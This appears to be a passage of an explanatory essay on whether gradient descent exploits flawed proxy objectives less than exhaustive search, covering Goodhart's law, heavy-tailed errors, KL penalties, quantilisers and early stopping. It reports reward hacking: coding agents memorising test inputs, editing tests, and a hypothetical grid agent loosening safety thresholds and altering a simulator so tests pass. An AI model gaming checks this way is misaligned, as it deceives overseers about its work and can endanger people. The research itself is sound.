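# Does gradient descent exploit flawed objectives less than exhaustive search would?

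## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning systems are trained by optimisation, which adjusts a system until it scores well on some measurable quantity. That quantity is usually only a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can score very well while doing badly at the real task. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this danger depends on the search method. Gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern neural networks, changes a system through many small steps. Some researchers think this makes it much less likely to exploit flaws in the score than an exhaustive search, which picks the highest-scoring option of all. Others think the difference is small, or that it disappears once training gets large enough.

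Suppose a company trains a language model to write software by running automated tests on its programs and making it more likely to write programs like those that passed. The developers want software that works, but the reward depends only on passing the tests. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding models, tests can establish that a patch passes but not that the model arrived at it by legitimate engineering. The model might have retrieved the original fix from the project's history or edited the tests.

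*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch in coding agents, which write, run and revise code with little supervision. The agents attempted 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. They could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set combined the same features the way a real user would, but required nothing beyond the written specification. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, so an agent that passes every visible test and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 0.4. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, while the hidden scores varied widely. One agent's attempt at a compiler was 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

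Researchers often write V for what the designers want (the true objective) and U for the measurable score that the search optimises instead (the proxy). In *SpecBench*, the visible pass rate is U and the hidden pass rate stands for V, though imperfectly, because it is also a proxy. Reward hacking means earning a high U without doing the intended task.

### Ways of searching

The most extreme search is argmax, which considers every option and picks the one with the highest U. Nobody can run it over all possible programs, so it serves mostly as an ideal limit. It worries people because if a real compiler fails one visible test due to a small bug and the lookup table passes them all, argmax returns the lookup table.

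Best-of-n is a practical approximation of exhaustive search. It draws n samples from a starting distribution, for instance n programs from a language model, and keeps the one with the highest U. There is no selection when n = 1, and as n grows, the result approaches the argmax over everything the distribution can produce.

Gradient descent never compares whole options in this way. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, gives the rule for its simplest form:

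w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here w is the list of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), L is the loss (a score on which lower is better), ∇L is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and η is the step size. If L is w² and the current weight is 3, the slope is 6, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4. When the aim is to raise a score, the sign flips and the procedure is called gradient ascent. A pass-or-fail test result has no slope in the weights, so reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, samples behaviour and raises the probability of each sample in proportion to its reward relative to a baseline. This method, called the policy gradient, is on average gradient ascent on expected reward.

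A mild optimiser improves U but is limited, by design or by proof, in how far it optimises. *Soft optimizer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a system that has to paint one car pink. A mild system paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes limiting optimisation according to how reliable the proxy is. One simple way to do this is with a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options. Nobody designed gradient descent to be mild, and the dispute is over whether it is mild anyway.

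### How a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, which *Against Proxy*, a philosophy paper, repeats, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

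- Regressional: U equals V plus noise, so selecting for high U also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: U and V go together in ordinary cases and come apart where U is extreme.
- Causal: someone raises U by a route that does not affect V, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the fact that someone is selecting on U.

The regressional kind is unavoidable and fairly harmless. Suppose V and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An option with U = 4 then has an average V of 2, and one with U = 6 has an average V of 3. The winner's score overstates its value, but the winner still has the highest expected V. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from the AI Safety Camp research programme, shows more generally that even when U is an unbiased estimate of V for every fixed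 option, the option that argmax selects has an expected V below its expected U, because argmax selects for positive error.

Extremal Goodhart is worse, since V can fall while U keeps rising. Garrabrant illustrates this with height in basketball. Among ordinary people, taller players are better on average. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

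Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal failure. In one, model insufficiency, the same relationship between U and V holds everywhere, but the designers have learned only an approximation of it from a limited range of cases. Suppose the true value is V = x − x³/300 and the designers have seen only values of x between 0 and 2. In that range the proxy U = x is wrong by less than 1.4 per cent, so leaving out the cubic term seems harmless. A search that maximises U pushes x upwards, but V peaks at about 6.7 when x is 10 and then declines. At x = 20, U is 20 and V is about −6.7.

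In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs from one region to another. The designers may have learned it perfectly for the region they observed, and it still fails beyond some threshold a:

V = U + x where U ≤ a, and V = U + y where U > a

with x and y now standing for two different error terms. One of the paper's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so that measured wind speed no longer predicts damage in the usual way. Another is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. The lookup-table compiler probably belongs here too. Among honest attempts at a compiler, passing more tests does mean a better compiler. Near a perfect score a different kind of program turns up, and for that kind the pass rate means almost nothing.

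How much optimization it takes to reach such a break depends on the search method. In an example Garrabrant described, U and V are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 10 standard deviations, typical V rises with U, peaks just below 6 when U is between 7 and 8, and then falls sharply, because near the circle's edge a point can have a high U only if its V is low. At U = 10 the only possible V is 0. A random draw exceeds U = 7 less than once in 700 billion tries, so best-of-n with any realistic n never reaches the range where V falls. Gradient ascent on U, starting at the centre with steps of 0.1, reaches the edge in a hundred steps.

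### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this question in a 2019 forum post titled *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?* He tended to think of optimisation as sampling many points and keeping the one with the highest U. He suspected that this was a poor model of most real optimisation, which climbs from a starting point by local moves. Conclusions about Goodhart's law drawn from this model might then overstate or understate the problem for gradient descent. He allowed that the sampling model might be adequate, in which case it would help to know why.

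His example was rocket design. In procedure A, an AI system optimises designs for a human-written specification, and a person looks through the results until they approve one. In procedure B, engineers first build a very accurate model of a human judge. The AI system then optimises designs for both the specification and the modelled judge's approval, and a person again looks through the results. Garrabrant was more worried about B, because its search optimises for approval and may find designs that win it for reasons unrelated to whether the rocket is any good. In A, the person's approval is still an independent check. His intuition was that approval is a decent proxy when someone samples designs, even very many, but a bad one when local search has optimised the designs to gain it. Adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that make a classifier err, added to his worry. He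 also said that he might be underestimating the danger in A by failing to imagine how many designs a person would have to sample before approving one.

Commenters on Garrabrant's post found weak points in this. One doubted that anyone would follow procedure A, because after a few bad designs the user would rewrite the specification instead of continuing to sample. Another thought the answer depended on the problem. If most solutions are safe but the uphill path from them leads to unsafe ones, local search does worse than sampling, but it is just as easy to construct problems where that does not happen.

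The objection that matters most for the wider debate was that B might look worse only because it optimises harder. This commenter argued that sampling tends to find a plan that a judge barely approves, while local search finds one that the judge approves of highly. If B also had to run through a great many designs before producing one that passed, the two procedures would be about equally worrying. Garrabrant's proposed experiment would remove this confusion by comparing V under the two kinds of search at the same U.

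Comparing the strength of two searches requires a unit. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes bits, the number of times one would have to halve the space of all possible outcomes to get down to the fraction at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top millionth represents about 20 bits, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about a million samples. The commenter who raised the objection about strength guessed that gradient descent on image classifiers performs somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of optimisation. Even a thousand bits would take random search around 10³⁰¹ samples.

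David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the four variants, argued that bits suit random search but fit gradient descent badly. They presuppose a ranking over the whole space of states, which gradient descent never computes. It follows the local slope and closes in on one part of the space at a very fine resolution while ignoring the rest, so it may miss a far better region elsewhere. A coarser search that finds that region is clearly more powerful, though Manheim did not know how to capture this in a formula. For example, a grid with 10 parameters and 100 values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, so finding the best one amounts to about 66 bits. On a smooth surface with a single valley, gradient descent may do the same job in a hundred steps or so. It is unclear whether those steps count as 66 bits of optimisation, and the number would change with a finer grid. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*,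 a later review, compares several proposed measures. For the question of mildness, bits describe the outcome reasonably well but are a poor description of how the search reached it, which is where gradient descent is supposed to differ.

### Where the search happens, and what "less prone" means

Writers often conflate three kinds of search when they argue about gradient descent. Gradient descent searches over a model's weights during training. A developer can also search over the model's outputs while the weights stay fixed, as in best-of-n. A trained system may itself search over plans, predicting the results of several and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Small steps and flat regions are features of the search over weights, and applying them to the other two searches requires a further argument.

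The levels are easy to confuse in *SpecBench*, which provides evidence about search over outputs. An outer program asks an agent for a codebase, scores it on the visible tests, and decides which version to develop further. The agent's weights don't change during this process, so any effect of gradient descent comes from earlier training. Zhao and colleagues tried three strategies for this search. With the agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores stayed at roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. Always keeping the best-scoring version so far produced the largest gap with a second agent, Codex, but did better than a branching tree search with a third, OpenCode.

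"Less prone" is just as slippery, and people who disagree about gradient descent sometimes mean different things by it:

- Better V at equal U. Two methods reach the same proxy score, and one of them leaves the true objective in better shape. This is Garrabrant's comparison, and it cancels out differences in strength.
- Better V at equal distance from the start. The usual measure of distance is KL divergence, the average over the trained model's outputs of ln(p/q), where p is the probability the trained model gives an output and q the probability the starting model gave it. The unit is the nat. A model that always produces one answer to which its starting model gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 has moved ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.
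- A better result where training in fact stops. Developers do not stop at a matched score or a matched distance. They stop when the money runs out, or when the results look good enough.

These comparisons can disagree. Suppose best-of-n reaches U = 60 with V = 50, and going further would take an impractical amount of compute. Gradient training has V = 55 when it reaches U = 60, so it is safer at equal U. But continuing takes little compute, so the developers train until U = 95, and V drops to 20. Comparing methods at equal distance can also mislead, because a method that has moved a long way without raising U much will look restrained when it is merely inefficient.

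Gradient descent may exploit flawed objectives less than exhaustive search because it visits so little of the space. It takes a limited number of small steps, each guided only by the local slope, so it may never reach an extreme exploit far from its starting point. One reply to Garrabrant compared this to water running downhill across the United States, which is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. Many designs similar to a working rocket probably nearly work too, whereas small changes to a rocket whose shape spells out a persuasive message to the experimenter would ruin the message. A preference for flat regions, where nearby weight settings have nearly the same score, may add to the effect if exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks. Researchers believed for decades that gradient descent on random batches of data has this preference,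 but IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes the question as one of the most contentious in deep learning.

However, gradient descent follows the slope of U, including its errors. Where the error U − V rises more steeply than V, the steps mainly increase the error, and making them smaller delays this but doesn't prevent it. Nothing guarantees that exploits are narrow or far away, either. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded coding models for passing leaky tests. In some of their training runs, the pass rate climbed while the rate of correct solutions under a stricter check stayed near zero. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments for a far larger training effort. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates in finished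 models range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Developers train all such models with some form of gradient descent, so much of that spread must come from something else, most likely the rewards, the data and the safeguards around them.

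## When pushing a proxy harder makes the result worse

Whether a flawed score stays useful or becomes worthless as it is optimised harder depends in large part on how its errors are distributed. This distribution matters under any search method.

### Light and heavy tails

Take the regressional kind of failure first, where U is V plus an independent error X:

U = V + X

If the proxy U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error, both standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), then the option with the highest U out of 1,000 has an average U of about 4.6 and an average V of about 2.3. A random choice averages 0 on both. In this case, selecting from more options always raises the average V, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

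Now suppose that only the shape of the error distribution changes, so that X has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled Student's t-distribution. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, but very large errors are much more common.

| Options sampled | Average V of the winner, normal error | Average V of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
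| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

In the last column, V improves at first and then falls back towards the average for a random option. The winner among a million options has a U of about 81, and nearly all of that is error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the normal errors above 4 are also above 5, compared with about half of the heavy-tailed errors above 4. When V and the error X are both normal, a very high total most likely comes from both being fairly high, but when X is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an enormous error on an otherwise ordinary option.

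Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They selected all options with U above a threshold and let the threshold rise, assuming that V and the error X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the selected options returns to the average V of all options. If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected options grows without limit. They call the first case catastrophic Goodhart. In that case, selection does no better on average than a random choice, but as long as the error is independent of V, it can't do worse.

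*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model but examines how well U tracks V among the top scorers. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly. With an exponential error and a V between 0 and 1, it reaches exactly zero at some point, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. With a power-law error it becomes negative, so the worse options among the top scorers have higher scores on average. For example, suppose the error's density falls off like 1/x⁴ and the top scorers are the options with a U of at least 10. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, and errors above 10 average 15, so its average score is 15 if it qualifies. An option with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, and errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score is 14.5.

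The power-law case gives a rough warning that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between U and V, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. However, when V also follows a power law, the point where harder selection makes the result worse can come much later, at around one option in four million in one example. If V has the heavier tail, that point never comes, and U becomes an excellent guide at the extreme.

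### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average U − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors are small near the starting model, because that is where its training data came from.

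Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail if U is heavy-tailed under the starting model. For any target score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, there is a model that beats the target while staying within that distance. Their proof works by making enormous scores slightly less rare. In the heavy-tailed example above, a score over 10,000 has a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion. Suppose a trained model produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Those outputs average about 15,000, so the average score rises by 15. The cost is roughly

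0.001 × ln(0.001 / (2 × 10⁻¹³)) ≈ 0.02 nats

If the model instead produces scores over a million one time in 100,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The average V hardly changes in either case. With normal errors, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 56 nats, and half of that gain would be in V.

Training won't necessarily find such a model. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow. A training run that learns from its own samples would also almost never encounter an output with a probability of 2 in 10 trillion. Still, the theorem shows that a small KL divergence alone is not evidence that a high score is genuine.

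Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a model using it 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats away from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. So these scores seem to be light-tailed, and if the errors were independent of true quality, further optimisation should have kept improving true quality. Yet other researchers have found that true quality falls under heavy optimisation against similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of true quality.

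### Errors that depend on the true objective

The least realistic assumption in these models is independence, which means that knowing an option's true quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. Any score with a maximum violates this assumption. If a test suite's pass rate can't exceed 1, a program can have an error of 0.9 only if its true quality is 0.1 or less. A bounded score has no heavy tail, so the argument about enormous scores doesn't apply to it, but the compiler built around memorised test inputs still gets the maximum score.

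Light tails are much less reassuring when the error depends on V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. Options with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other options have no error. An option without error scores 6 or more only if its V is at least 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. About once in a thousand draws, an option with V between −1 and 1 has an error large enough to reach the same score. The average V of the selected options therefore stays at 1 or below however high the threshold goes, even though far better options exist and the proxy scores them without error.

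Pushing a proxy harder can make the true result much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the error in the proxy U averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true goal V, but has heavier tails where V is lower. As selection on U gets stronger, the average V eventually falls towards minus infinity. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test for choosing the algorithm's settings assumed that users hold on to their own tastes ten times as firmly as they really do. Over 100,000 random settings, the test result and users' true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the best test result, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, when a true score of 56,539 was available. The search used random sampling, so the failure did not require gradient descent.

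*Constructing Goodhart*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's question about gradient descent, gives a different account of where harmful errors come from. In the discussion under that question, one participant had argued that if a proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it. *Constructing Goodhart* accepts this and concludes that random noise is the wrong model. It instead treats the proxy as one node in a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories judged by the number of nails they made. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects value only through the number, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so choosing a mould by the count favours smaller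 nails.

Whether pushing for more nails does harm depends on the starting point. If the mould is random, it is as likely to be too big as too small, so the push may well improve the nails' size too. Real factories have usually already made the improvements that make nothing else worse. They are at a Pareto optimum, so raising the count must make some other quality worse. Even then, total value may rise for a while if the factory had been making too few nails.

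In a toy version adapted from one in the comments, let x be the number of nails, y their size, and V = xy, and suppose the factory can reach any combination with x² + y² ≤ 2. Its managers optimise x alone. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, V is 0.5. Raising x to 1 raises V to 1 and brings the factory to the limit of what it can make, so making more nails now requires making them smaller. At x = 1.3, V has dropped to about 0.72, and at the maximum x, about 1.41, y and V are both 0. An exhaustive search for the highest x goes directly to that last point. Gradient ascent passes through x = 1, where V is highest, but ends in the same place if nothing stops it.

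By this reasoning, the effect of pushing a proxy harder depends on the stage of training. A network with random weights is far from a Pareto optimum, so early training on almost any sensible proxy should improve many things at once. A language model that developers have already tuned for helpfulness, accuracy and style is probably much closer to one, so raising one score further is more likely to make something else worse.

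### Limits that come with a guarantee

Developers rarely know the tails of their errors or how those errors depend on V. A quantiliser limits the damage without that knowledge if it picks from the top fraction q of a distribution people already trust, such as the actions a human would probably take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, gives a guarantee that the expected harm from relying on a quantiliser is at most 1/q times the expected harm from relying on the trusted distribution.

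A quantiliser samples only from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, which makes each option at most 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution causes a disaster one time in a million. In the worst case, every disastrous option scores in the top 1 per cent, and the quantiliser causes a disaster one time in 10,000. The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, and nobody has to specify in advance what the disaster might be. Taylor showed that quantilising is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way.

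The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution, and it weakens when a system makes many choices. After ten choices with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions could be 10²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Developers also have to choose q, which *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes deriving from a bound on the proxy's average error under the trusted distribution. If that error is at most 0.01, then at q = 0.1 the average error among the selected options is at most 0.1. But provable bounds tend to be loose. The post cites one that limits the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16 per cent, when the estimated rate is 1.8 per cent. A developer relying on such a bound would have to make q about nine times as large as necessary. The bound also provides almost no information about situations that never occur in the training distribution.

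Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. The winner can be disastrous only if at least one of the n samples is, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single sample. With n = 100 and a base risk of one in a million, the risk is again at most one in 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes the corresponding results for distance. No output's log-probability rises by more than ln n, and the KL divergence is at most

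ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

This protection runs out as n grows. With a million samples, the chance that at least one is disastrous is 63 per cent. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can be as good as any method if n is right and the starting model gives good responses enough probability, but that it degrades once n passes a critical point. They also proved a limit for every method that samples from the starting model and uses an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the starting model's outputs, and let C measure how much more likely an ideal model is to give its responses than the starting model is. In the worst case, any such method, however it chooses among samples, falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ × √C × ε. If C is 100 and ε is 0.05,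 the shortfall is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more positive about best-of-n. They measure success by how often the chosen response beats one from the starting model, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under fairly weak conditions, though too large an n still leads to reward hacking. Both groups propose variants that penalise responses the starting model would rarely give, and prove that the variants' performance does not get worse as n increases.

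Argmax over all possible options has no such bound. It returns the highest-scoring option even if the trusted distribution would produce it only once in 10³⁰ tries.

Gradient descent has no such bound either, because nothing in its update rule limits how much more likely a given output becomes. An output that the starting model gave once in a million tries can become the trained model's usual answer. A limit on KL divergence gives only limited protection, because it restricts an average over outputs instead of each output separately. Best-of-100 sampling moves at most 3.6 nats from the starting model and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 0.01 per cent. Training that moves the model the same 3.6 nats could raise it to about 30 per cent. Gradient descent may never do this in practice. But a quantiliser is mild by definition, whereas the claim that gradient descent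 is mild has to be supported by how training moves through the space of weights, or by experiments.

### Competence as the cause of catastrophe

The bounds above take for granted that the trusted distribution is fairly safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why unskilled behaviour might be safe, and why skilled pursuit of a flawed objective might not be. Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises a proxy reward, under these conditions:

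- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designers fix it before the agent learns how its environment works.
- The agent then knows the environment fully and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome, so learning about one reveals nothing about the rest.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to which ones are good.

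They compare two kinds of uninformed agent. An agent with an uninformed policy, such as a robot controlled by a neural network with random weights, has no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An agent with an uninformed reward has perfect information about the environment but optimises an arbitrary objective. A highly capable robot with such a reward might rearrange the world into a state that scores well on that objective, and almost none of those states would be good for people. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between the performance levels of these two agents.

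An agent needs skill to do serious damage. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce recorded outages but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could fix the reward once they noticed this trick, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

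The theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designers' preferences that a safe reward must contain:

information ≥ d / p

The term p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The factor d, a KL divergence, increases as safe outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the benchmark for arbitrary optimisation (its average value plus half a standard deviation) is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot for human judges to supply but small compared with a modern training set. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger number because they define an outcome as a whole future history of the system. Specifying one safe history might take terabytes, and since most histories are unattainable,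 the designers would need to specify millions or billions of alternatives. How alarming the theorem is depends mostly on whether this is the right way to define outcomes.

They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, for an agent that trades off proxy reward against KL divergence from the best uninformed policies instead of simply maximising the proxy. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some amount of optimisation pressure will make the agent do better than those policies, provided the policies sometimes differ in true value. Too much pressure still leads to catastrophe. They name early stopping and keeping a model close to its starting point as practical ways to limit capability.

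Several of these conditions fit a gradient-trained system badly. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment completely and always chooses the highest-scoring policy, which no training run produces. It also assumes that values are independent across outcomes, but a reward model that has learned that one kind of sabotage is bad will usually give low scores to similar kinds. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed reward, while developers revise their rewards between training runs when they find exploits.

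In one respect, though, real training may be less safe than this model suggests. Random behaviour is safe in the model because it contains no knowledge of the world. Developers start reward training from a language model that has already learned a great deal about software, people and institutions, so they don't have the theorem's harmless starting point.

Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy the system with its weights frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, and the paper leaves open the conditions under which it is safe. Early stopping limits optimisation pressure, so gradient-trained systems may well be in the range where a flawed proxy still does more good than harm. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable amount of pressure exists for some proxy, not how much that is. A training run that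 ends when the budget runs out could apply too little pressure or too much.

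## What a limited number of steps does

Gradient descent has no inherent limit on how far it can push a proxy, but every training run ends after a limited number of steps. For simple losses, one can calculate exactly how far those steps go. They get nearly to the optimum in some directions and barely move in others, so whether a short run is safer than exhaustive search depends on which directions contain the proxy's errors.

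### Fast and slow directions

Take a loss with one weight w, an optimum at w*, and a curvature λ, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the optimum:

L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)²

The slope is λ(w − w*), so a step of size η gives

w(t+1) − w* = (1 − ηλ)(w(t) − w*)

Each step removes the same fraction, ηλ, of the remaining distance. After t steps the weight has therefore covered

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

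of the way to its optimum. If ηλ is 0.1, that comes to 10 per cent after one step, 65 per cent after ten and 99.5 per cent after 50. If ηλ is 0.001, 50 steps cover only 4.9 per cent. A quadratic loss with many weights separates into independent directions, each with its own curvature, and the formula applies to each of them.

Now suppose there are two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The proxy U is highest at a = b = 1, but the true objective is

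V = −(a − 1)² − b²

so the proxy is right about a and wrong about b. Argmax picks a = b = 1, where V is −1, exactly what it was at the start. The table shows what gradient training does when one weight has ηλ = 0.1 and the other has ηλ = 0.001.

| Steps | Fast weight | Slow weight | V if a is the fast one | V if b is the fast one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.05 | −0.002 | −1.89 |
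| 700 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

When a is fast, stopping after 50 steps gives almost the best possible V and 99.1 per cent of the available improvement in the proxy, U. Gaining the last 0.9 per cent takes thousands more steps and reverses nearly all of the gain in V.

When b is fast, 50 steps again reach 99.1 per cent of U but leave V far worse than either argmax or no training would. Training for longer would help here. So stopping early protects V only when the proxy's error is slower to learn than the task.

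In this example, a direction is slow because U depends on it only weakly. This further limits the protection to errors that add little to the score, because an error that adds a lot for a small change in the weights lies in a fast direction.

### Stopping early as a penalty

Statisticians often restrain a model with a ridge penalty, which adds ½μw² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. The weight then settles at a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the way to its optimum. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared this with gradient descent in the limit of very small steps and found that the two behave alike when

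μ = 1/(ηt)

With that match, the expected squared error of gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, however long training lasts. If η is 0.1 in the example above, 50 steps correspond to μ = 0.2. Ridge then puts the fast weight at 0.83 and the slow one at 0.048, while gradient descent puts them at 0.995 and 0.049. Both methods leave the slow weight near its start, but gradient descent hardly restrains the fast one.

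Ali and colleagues also give the penalty that reproduces gradient descent exactly. It has a different strength in each direction:

λ / ((1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1)

After 50 steps, this is 0.005 for the fast weight and 0.195 for the slow one, nearly 40 times as much. It shrinks in both directions as t grows.

A penalty on slow directions makes sense in ordinary statistics, where the data are a true pattern plus random noise. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, worked out when it helps, for almost any schedule of step sizes. Further training along a direction reduces the error from the pattern the model has not yet learned, but it increases the error from fitting noise. On average the best fraction of the distance to leave uncovered is

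τ² / (Λσ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the noise, σ² is the typical squared distance between the starting weight and the true one, and Λ measures how much the data vary along that direction. Suppose σ² and τ² are both 1. Where Λ is 99, training should cover 99 per cent of the distance, and where Λ is 0.01, it should cover 1 per cent. Directions with a large Λ are also the ones gradient descent learns fastest. It therefore learns first what the data determine well and leaves until last what is mostly noise, and Sonthalia and colleagues proved that if a run would otherwise go past these fractions in every direction, stopping at some finite point is better than continuing.

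This result doesn't apply to a reward with systematic errors. If human raters consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, every batch of training data pushes the model towards confidence, and there is no reason to expect the model to learn this slowly. Stopping early should help more with errors that vary between examples, such as a rater's occasional slip.

The optimiser also affects how much faster some directions move than others. Muon, a recent alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions move at about the same rate. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), plain stochastic gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all together. If both weights in the example moved at the rate of the fast one, 50 steps would take both to 0.995 and V would be about −0.99. In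 experiments with spurious features, which predict the right answer only by coincidence, the paper also found that optimisers that learn features in sequence can do better than those that don't. Learning in sequence would do harm if the spurious feature were the stronger one.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) adds that the random noise from small batches of data restores the sequence under Muon, at least in simple matrix problems. Large-scale training tends to use large batches, which have less of this noise. *MiMo-V2.6* switched to a variant of Muon before reinforcement learning because its previous optimiser gained less and less from larger batches. Its batches contain about 25,000 attempts at tasks, and the matrix results can't show how much of the sequence remains at that size.

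### Small movements, large effects

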